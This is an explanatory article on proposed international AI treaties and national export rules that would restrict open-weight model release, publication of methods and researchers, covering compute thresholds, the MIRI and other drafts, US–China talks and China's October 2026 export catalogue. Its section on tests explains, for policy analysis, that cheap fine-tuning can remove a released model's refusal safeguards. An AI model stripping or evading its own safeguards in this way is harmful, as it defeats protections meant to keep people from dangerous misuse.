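# International AI agreements that would restrict open-weight release and publication

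## What these agreements would restrict and why

Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence usually begin with limits on training new models. Some also try to govern diffusion, the spread of AI capability from the developers who first reach it to everyone else. Those that do would restrict the public release of trained models, publication of the methods behind them, and the work or movement of researchers who know how to build them. None is in force. All are drafts written since 2023 by researchers and campaigners, mostly out of concern about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

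The drafts raise disputes over whether the restrictions would work and whether they would be fair. Files, papers and people cross borders easily, so a law may slow them without stopping them. A country with no leading AI company gets much of its AI capability from free downloads and public research, so it may have more to lose from closing those channels than the United States or China does.

### Released weights

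A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Training starts with nearly random weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of data. The weights store whatever the model learns, but nobody writes them by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads code.

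An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are stored as a file, which can take a data center months to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight release. It can delete the file from its own site, but by then others have copied it to private drives and mirror sites in many countries, and those copies run without any contact with the developer. Safety training offers limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further so that it refuses fewer harmful requests.

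Hosted access leaves the owner in control of the model, which stays on the owner's servers while users send requests over the internet. The owner can log or filter those requests, bar a customer, or withdraw the service. A rival that collects enough of the model's outputs can still train another model on them, a technique called distillation, and build a partial imitation without access to the weights.

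Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and much of the training code, so a recipient can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. This makes the label "open source", which people often apply to these models, misleading. A programmer can read and correct source code and use it to rebuild the program, whereas weights are closer to the finished program. An agreement that banned the release of powerful weights could leave ordinary open-source software alone, but a ban on sharing training methods would also restrict some of that software, because much training code is open source.

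The case for restricting open-weight release rests mostly on the loss of control that follows it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the misuses that worry drafters, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a hosted model turns out to give such help, a government can order one company to stop, but it has no one to order once a model's weights are public.

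### Published methods

A paper on training methods helps readers build a model, or build a better one at lower cost, even though it doesn't give them one. The drafters are concerned here about algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

The standard measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP, and a compute threshold is a legal limit set in that unit. A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time because the same capability takes fewer FLOP to reach each year. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now could be trained under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The smallest cluster of chips worth monitoring shrinks at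 the same rate, and Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

The trend also hides sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress in one step. Another jump of that size, or a different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, could undo a cap with little warning.

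The threefold rate might not hold under an agreement, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, and a cap would forbid some of them. But a slower rate would only postpone the problem, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, even though they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

Publishing a technology can also remove it from export controls, because export-control systems commonly contain a public-domain exemption for technology that has already been published. Where this exemption applies, a government that wants to keep a method from spreading has to act before the paper appears.

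### People who carry know-how

Papers seldom record the failed attempts, the settings that made a large run stable, or the judgment about which experiment to try next. The people who did the work take that knowledge with them when they change employer or country, and a ban on releasing weights or publishing would not prevent this.

The drafters are also interested in researchers as a source of evidence about compliance. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a data center draws, but those checks could miss work on a new algorithm, which may need only a few people and a modest number of machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research in question, which they consider few enough for governments to check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. Much of the drafts' treatment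 of researchers is therefore monitoring to check that no secret work is under way.

### The main drafts

In treaty language, states that have joined an agreement are parties and all others are non-parties. Four drafts matter most here.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the earliest of these agreements, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, in 2023. It would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹.

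The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in March 2025, is the mildest of the four. Developers could exceed a compute threshold only under audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Its online supplement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would cap training, put large clusters of chips under inspection, and ban some AI research.

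Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of ASI, published a fuller version of the book's treaty in November 2025. Much of its wording is the same, including a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The book's treaty has a governing council of 15 states, ten of them elected, while the council in the MIRI draft starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto.

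*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and three co-authors, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, often come up alongside these agreements, but they are policy plans and contain no full treaty text. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats keeping weights from terrorists and other rogue actors as a form of nonproliferation.

| Draft | Release of weights | Publication of methods | People |
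|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Direct, above the cap: bans transfer and possession | No limit | No limit; protects whistleblowers |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Indirect: audits and a power to pause development | Not among the main measures | Not among the main measures |
| If Anyone Builds It | Indirect: cap on training | Direct: bans publishing or teaching banned research | Direct: interviews, monitoring of jobs and whereabouts |
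| Scher and colleagues | Indirect: cap on training | Bans the underlying research | Direct: interviews and other checks on researchers |

Only the Miotti and Wasil treaty would restrict transferring a model itself. Its general ban covers "transfer" and "possession" as well as development, so it would apply to anyone who posted the weights of a model above the cap, and apparently to anyone who kept a copy. That could include a great many people. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that has been publicly downloadable since January 2025. The treaty would also require states to prepare emergency plans for stopping the proliferation of a dangerous model. It gives the example of withdrawing access to the interface customers use, which works for a hosted model but would not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

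The book's treaty and the MIRI draft take the simpler approach of preventing the release of models above a cap by banning their training. This does not cover models that are already public, or new models below the cap, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more capable, potentially much more, than models of the same size today. The article on training in If Anyone Builds It would let an international agency demand a copy of a mid-sized model and pause the training run if the model showed worrying abilities, but it has no rule on what the developer may do with the weights afterwards.

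A capability threshold, a legal limit based on what a model can do, would seem a more natural test for release than a limit based on what went into the model. Drafters mostly avoid it because capability tests are poor. Scholefield and colleagues report that results can change when testers reword a prompt, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Computing is easier to police because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain.

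Where to set the compute threshold is less clear. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP, in the Miotti and Wasil treaty, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in a plan from the campaign group PauseAI, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, but this places duties on the developer and does not ban the model. Scher and colleagues set their own limit low because they concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities.

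### Where diplomacy stands

No known international agreement in force restricts the release of weights or the publication of AI methods. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues surveyed existing instruments, including the OECD's AI principles, a UNESCO recommendation on ethics, the G7's code of conduct for developers and a Council of Europe convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They found that many such initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. National export rules are separate from these agreements, and China issued a draft of its own in October 2026.

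Talks between the United States and China matter most, because the MIRI draft assumes that both would lead the agreement. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times on a commerce ministry briefing.

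Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted at the time that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement. Two matching statements followed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The statements set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

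The American statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the two sides are negotiating about ASI in the drafters' sense.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the United States and China expected to use their talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to addressing open weights, and it includes no commitment to withhold a model. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

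Most recently, at a further meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice, as Udinmwen pointed out nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). That same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

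This is a small start compared with the drafts. The incident channel resembles the hotline in the Miotti and Wasil treaty, and Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures before limiting training or research. But the United States currently rejects the kind of binding global rule that all four drafts depend on. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

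## Limits on releasing model weights

An agreement could keep a powerful model's weights from becoming public by banning the training run that would produce them. It could instead allow the training but ban publishing the weights of models above a certain size, or let developers publish only after tests show that a model is safe enough. The book's treaty and the MIRI draft rely on the training ban. Miotti and Wasil add a ban on transferring large models. Some people advocate making release depend on tests, but none of the four drafts includes this.

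The MIRI draft, the most detailed of the four, restricts new training but not existing weights. None of its fifteen articles limits the publication of weights or requires anyone to delete a public model or stop running it.

### Banning the training run

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban post-training, which is further training after a model's main training run, above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP that stay under those limits would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller runs without approval.

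Post-training usually refers to later stages of development, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. The draft uses the term for any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect, and *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It has the same rule. Without this rule, a company could take a large model from 2025 and train it for almost another 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both texts also try to stop developers from understating how much computation they use. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a developer might argue that low-precision operations should count for less because they require fewer computing resources. The texts count either the total number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

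The developer estimates the measurement before training starts. Under the MIRI draft, it would report the estimate to an international technical body, along with all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list. As in the book's treaty, the technical body could then demand copies of the model and pause the run.

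The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is easier on developers. Its Article IV would let a training run go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period any number of times. Both texts would let systems for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

The MIRI draft would back up the developer's estimate with limits on hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues calculate that it would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but breaking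 the ban would take much longer.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the model will be able to do. They limit computing power as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also want to act before a dangerous model exists, because governments would otherwise need more invasive measures to control its use as well. If its weights were openly released, governments could have to police everyone with a copy.

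### Models that are already public

Scher and colleagues cite two open-weight models that are slightly over their limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. If the agreement had been in force, neither company could legally have trained its model, so neither could have released it. On 16 H100s, the training runs would have taken roughly eight and ten years, respectively.

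But the two models are public, so anyone could still download and run them, and the agreement would affect them only when someone trained them further. The table shows how much further training a single run could add to these models and to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are also open-weight. DeepSeek developed V3 into R1. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

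| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit | Largest legal post-training run, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 | 0.3% |

The post-training limit could matter considerably. DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, by training V3 further. The training compute estimates for the two models differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP. Both estimates are rounded, so the true gap could be quite a bit smaller, but it probably still exceeds the 10²³ limit. If V3 had been public when the agreement took effect, the limit would probably have stopped anyone from turning it into R1 in one run. However, the training article applies its limits to each run separately and does not specify whether several smaller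 runs on the same model count together.

As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that for those with public weights "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". On this point their draft is weaker than the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they cite as a precedent. That treaty set limits below what navies already had and listed by name the ships to scrap. Other countries can watch a navy scrap a ship, but no government can show that it has destroyed every copy of a file.

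The date of an agreement matters as much as its threshold. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open-weight models. All four would stay in circulation under a training ban signed today. Developers would release more models during a long negotiation, and a developer that saw the ban coming would have a reason to publish early.

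Developers could also publish new models that stayed under the limits. Inspectors can refuse a training run and might approve one only if the developer promised to keep the weights private, but the text does not include this condition. An appendix to the MIRI draft suggests that the United States prepare by working with China on standards for open model weights and for testing, aimed at risks such as biological weapons. The agreement itself contains no such standard.

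### Banning release above a compute threshold

Miotti and Wasil's proposed ban on transfer and possession would also apply to models that are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1. A government could enforce the ban against large hosting sites and companies, but hardly against individuals who keep copies on private drives.

A narrower ban would let companies train large models and sell hosted access to them, but not publish the weights. None of the four drafts proposes this ban on its own. The developer would declare how much computing it had used, and a regulator could check the claim against data center records before the weights went online. Such a rule would preserve much of the model's usefulness, but the finished weights would still exist, and an employee could leak them or a hacker could steal them.

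Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, while the strongest American models are closed. An international ban on releasing weights would therefore fall mainly on Chinese companies and leave the business of their American rivals largely untouched. China could reasonably see the ban as aimed at its own industry, and would probably want something in exchange for agreeing to it.

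One advantage of regulating release is that it happens in public. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open-weight models are a rare subject on which an agreement would be both technically verifiable and in the interests of the United States and China. If a Chinese company published a model above an agreed limit, American officials could download it the same day without sending an inspector, but by then everyone else could have downloaded it too.

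A model's training compute would be hard to check from its weights file alone. The file shows how many parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) the model has, but not how much text the developer trained it on. A government that distrusted the developer's declared figure would need the training records or a rough estimate. It could test the model's abilities directly, however, which is one reason to base a release rule on capability.

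### Making release depend on tests

The leading proposal of this kind comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. They call this a tiered approach, though they do not number the tiers or say which test results would put a model in which tier. Their text describes these levels of access:

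- **Open download.** Anyone can have the weights. Özcan and colleagues expect this to remain appropriate for most systems.
- **Verified access.** Only credentialed researchers can download the weights, under security rules like those that biomedical databases such as UK Biobank apply to sensitive data. This is for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value.
- **Sandboxed access.** Researchers can experiment with the model in a controlled environment but never hold the weights.
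- **No release.** The developer keeps the weights private because no form of release is safe enough.

National AI safety institutes would lead in setting thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One template is the safety case, which Britain's AI Security Institute uses. A safety case makes a precise claim about a system's safety, gives the evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Developers would assess the risk before release, and more advanced systems would face stricter conditions. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in Transformer by the same authors, repeats this proposal. Models that are already public could stay public, since many may count as low-risk under a credible standard.

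The case for a common standard is that companies now make very different decisions about similar models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and added protections to it. Soon after, DeepSeek released the weights of an updated R1, which by July scored higher than Opus 4 on a broad set of capability benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure the danger Anthropic was worried about.

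*Beyond the Binary* is a plan for writing a standard, and it leaves the thresholds to the safety institutes. A treaty would need those thresholds, but the institutes may not want the same ones. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Britain's institute focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications, while the American institute's direction was uncertain. They consider formal international certification the ideal route but too slow for AI.

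American and Chinese officials could also agree on test results and still disagree about whether to allow a release. Something similar happened with two reports on AI and biological weapons that Özcan and colleagues compare, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organization RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet automate the creation of a biological threat and that anyone attempting it would still need considerable expertise. But the reports looked at different kinds of AI, and RAND was much more worried about how quickly general-purpose models were approaching expert performance.

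Verified access also depends on every recipient keeping the file secure. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and a copy was circulating online about a week later. Sandboxed access avoids this problem, but it is much closer to hosted access than to open release.

### Where compute misleads

Compute thresholds are clear. Two governments can agree on what 10²⁴ FLOP means, but they may struggle to agree on what counts as serious help with a cyberattack. However, training compute is only loosely related to what a model can do.

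A ban on releasing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest models of 2024. The model used far less compute than this limit, which *The Open Weight Paradox* takes from an American export rule. It scored 87.3% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while OpenAI's closed GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.5%.

A lower limit covers more models, including some that may be harmless. By the estimates MIRI uses, lowering the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP would have raised the number of models covered in 2025 from about 30 to between 50 and 100. DeepSeek-R1 would have been among them. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, but it suggests that the MIRI limit would have prohibited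 some models whose release did no catastrophic harm. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit, partly to allow for algorithmic progress.

Distillation further weakens the link between a model's FLOP count and its abilities. Anthropic describes it as much more compute-efficient than training a model from scratch, and says it has brought the best Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. The MIRI draft counts the operations used to adjust a model's own weights, so the total for a small model distilled from a large one would leave out the computing that went into the large one. The small model could then be more capable than anyone would expect from its FLOP count.

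### Where tests mislead

A test shows what a model can do at the time, but people who download the weights can change the model afterwards. This matters less for hosted models, which stay under the owner's control.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht uses Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5 to explain the difference between releasing hosted models and releasing open weights. The US government accepted Fable 5's release after long negotiations in which Anthropic demonstrated its classifiers, programs that help ensure the model refuses dangerous requests. Leicht argues that this approach will never work for open weights, because users can train such guardrails out of a model. A developer could instead try to make the model incapable of dangerous work, but Leicht expects that further training could reverse that too.

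The amount of computing involved can be very small. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, and then by six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives the published total:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

By the same formula, fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens of new text, a generous amount for teaching it to stop refusing requests, would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is one four-hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report. The limit on post-training might prevent a major upgrade to an old model, but it would not stop someone from removing the model's safeguards.

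Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which people fine-tuned models for ordinary purposes and made them less safe without noticing, and standard tests often missed the change. Scher and colleagues point out that even without further training, a newly discovered way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test.

Before a model's weights are released, testers can strip out its refusals, fine-tune it on dangerous material and measure what it can then do. This gives a much better estimate of the risk than testing the model as the developer made it, but it only covers methods that the testers know about and can afford. Someone may find a better method a year after release, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

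Other researchers are trying to build protections into the weights themselves. Özcan and colleagues discuss safeguards that resist removal, encryption that blocks changes without a key, and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They consider all three early-stage. If one proved reliable, capability tests would be much more informative, because their results would still hold after release.

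### Revising the thresholds

The introduction to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that its thresholds should be treated as guesses that need further study. In both texts, the main safeguard if the thresholds are wrong is a technical body that can change them.

In the MIRI draft, this body could test any model that developers had trained under its monitoring. It could lower the limit if models just under 10²⁴ FLOP proved more capable than expected, and its director could do so immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. An emergency change would last 30 days and then need approval from the agreement's Executive Council, where either the United States or China could block it.

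In this arrangement, compute determines which models inspectors examine, and capability tests show whether the compute threshold is in the right place. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty similarly requires developers that cross its compute threshold to accept audits. This is probably the most sensible way to use two imperfect measures, because inspectors don't have to test every small model or rely on FLOP alone to judge the danger.

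However, revising the limit works much better for training than for release. Suppose the technical body lowered the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in the agreement's third year because tests had revealed a danger. The change would stop new training runs in that range, but it would not affect models that developers had published in the first two years, including the ones that prompted the change. To prevent this, an agreement would need to require testing before publication for every model in the monitored range. Neither the book's treaty nor the MIRI draft includes this requirement.

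### What companies and governments are asking for

Recent calls to slow down AI have mostly not proposed restricting open release. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) summarizes the essay's main commitments as admitting outside evaluators to Anthropic and asking governments to require the same of every other leading company.

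*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None is specifically about open weights, but a testing requirement could delay an open release if the law applied to companies that publish their models. In a July statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The company instead wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

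Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, proposes the reverse of a release ban, a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Internal and research models would be exempt. Gold believes this would slow AI development, presumably because companies would earn less from models that anyone could copy. The law would also make every commercial model impossible to recall.

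The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Open release makes this harder for deployment, because a hosted model has one operator to audit, while an open-weight model may have thousands, many of them unknown to the developer.

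Governments are only starting to address the release of model weights. China's draft export rules of October 2026 include three tests for deciding which models to control. The United States has a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports this exclusion and attributes it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. The exclusion seems to cover Chinese models that many American companies use and American models from developers such as Meta.

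The Wire China article suggests starting modestly, with regular meetings between American and Chinese experts to compare their concerns about open-weight models. They could later draw up shared standards for the riskiest ones. Hedlin reports a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If testers found a dangerous ability in a new closed model, governments would have roughly that long to agree on a rule before an open-weight model had the same ability.

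## National export rules on model weights

China and the United States have both applied export-control law to AI models. Under such law, a government lists goods and technologies that require a license to export, and it can ban export of the most sensitive ones. Both governments have had to decide which models are advanced enough to list, how to treat open-weight release, and whether hosted access is an export. Treaty negotiators would face the same questions and would probably start from the rules their own officials had already written.

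### China's draft catalogue

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Announcement No. 48, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries accepted comments until November 15 and do not appear to have published a final catalogue yet.

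China has proposed revising its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted, according to an interview with a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies it covers and require a license for the other 26. The ban would cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, while AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need a license.

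A large model would need a license if it met any one of three tests. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the announcement's first annex item by item, gives them as follows:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

A model's training data can also make it subject to export controls. According to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, China would ban exports of large models trained on its "core data" and require a license to export models of any size trained on "important data" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Both are categories in Chinese data security law, and core data is the more sensitive.

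The list also includes AI chip design at 14 nanometers or below, technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips, and advanced agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks.

### Three ways to catch a model

The compute threshold is a hundred times the cap in the MIRI draft. Llama 3.1 405B would fall below both numerical limits, so only the top-ten test could have applied to it.

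The parameter test catches models that are very large but took relatively little computing to train. Many developers now use a design called mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek's work on this design greatly reduced the computing its models needed, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The training total depends on the parameters in use, so the usual rule of thumb (six times parameters times tokens) gives very different results for two models of the same size. A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters would reach the compute threshold after about 8 trillion tokens:

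10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹² tokens

If it used only 50 billion of them at a time, it would need about 330 trillion tokens, far more than the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens

Parameter counts are also easier to verify than training compute. If China's list became part of an agreement, American officials could check an open-weight model's size and public ranking without entering a Chinese data center. But a developer could easily avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

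The top-ten test is the closest either government has come to a capability threshold for general models, but it measures rank instead of danger. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would drop out of the top ten once enough better models appeared, even though it could still give that help. If a model ranked ninth and met neither numerical test, its developer could wait a few months and then export it without a license. The test makes more sense if the goal is to protect a technological lead. The spokesperson said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue when those technologies were no longer advanced.

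### Registration and licenses

The announcement requires companies to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list. This requirement took effect immediately, on October 16, and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It also applies to exports already under way. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The duty covers transfers of ownership abroad, licenses for use abroad, and cases where a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of Chinese technology. MOFCOM can add other situations by notice. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal.

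These questions suit a sale to one customer better than a file anyone can download, but companies are registering open-weight releases anyway. Yuyuan Tantian said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had "successfully completed the registration process and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

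Token Runner notes that registration is not a license, although the word "rights" suggests that the government had approved the releases. The announcement describes no procedure for refusing a registration, and the two companies finished the process within six days, which both suggest a light review. Little changed for users abroad, who could already use DeepSeek's models, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out.

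Licensing would begin once the catalogue is final. The spokesperson said the central question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so the requirements would depend on how a foreign user gets the model.

| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website or programming interface | No export license |
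| A lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | No export license |
| Open-weight release | License, issued almost automatically |
| Deployment on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | License, possibly automatic |
| Other local deployment abroad | Ordinary license |
| Download of weights that are already public | No export license |

The lightweight version is an exception to the spokesperson's principle because its weights leave China. The interview gives no size limit for such a version.

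The draft's treatment of open release is harder to reconcile with concern about misuse. A company would need an ordinary license to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers. It could release the same weights to everyone, including the bank, under a license that the ministry describes as close to "file and export", and the public-domain exemption would cover the weights from then on. The draft therefore gives companies a reason to publish if they find ordinary licensing slow.

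China has commercial and diplomatic reasons for this choice. People's Daily, citing the industry ministry, reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models. The spokesperson said the government wants to support open-source AI and promised easier exports to members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

The policy could still become stricter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft is much milder, but it creates a licensing step for open releases. The government could later block a release by no longer granting the license automatically.

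### The case of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open-weight model at the time, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Moonshot published the full weights on July 27, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*.

K3 is 40 percent over the size limit, which alone would make it a restricted model. It may also have met the top-ten test when it came out, since it led Frontend Code Arena, a public ranking for web programming. The ministry might not count that ranking as a mainstream evaluation, though. Moonshot does not need to register K3, because the model's weights had been public for more than 11 weeks when the announcement appeared.

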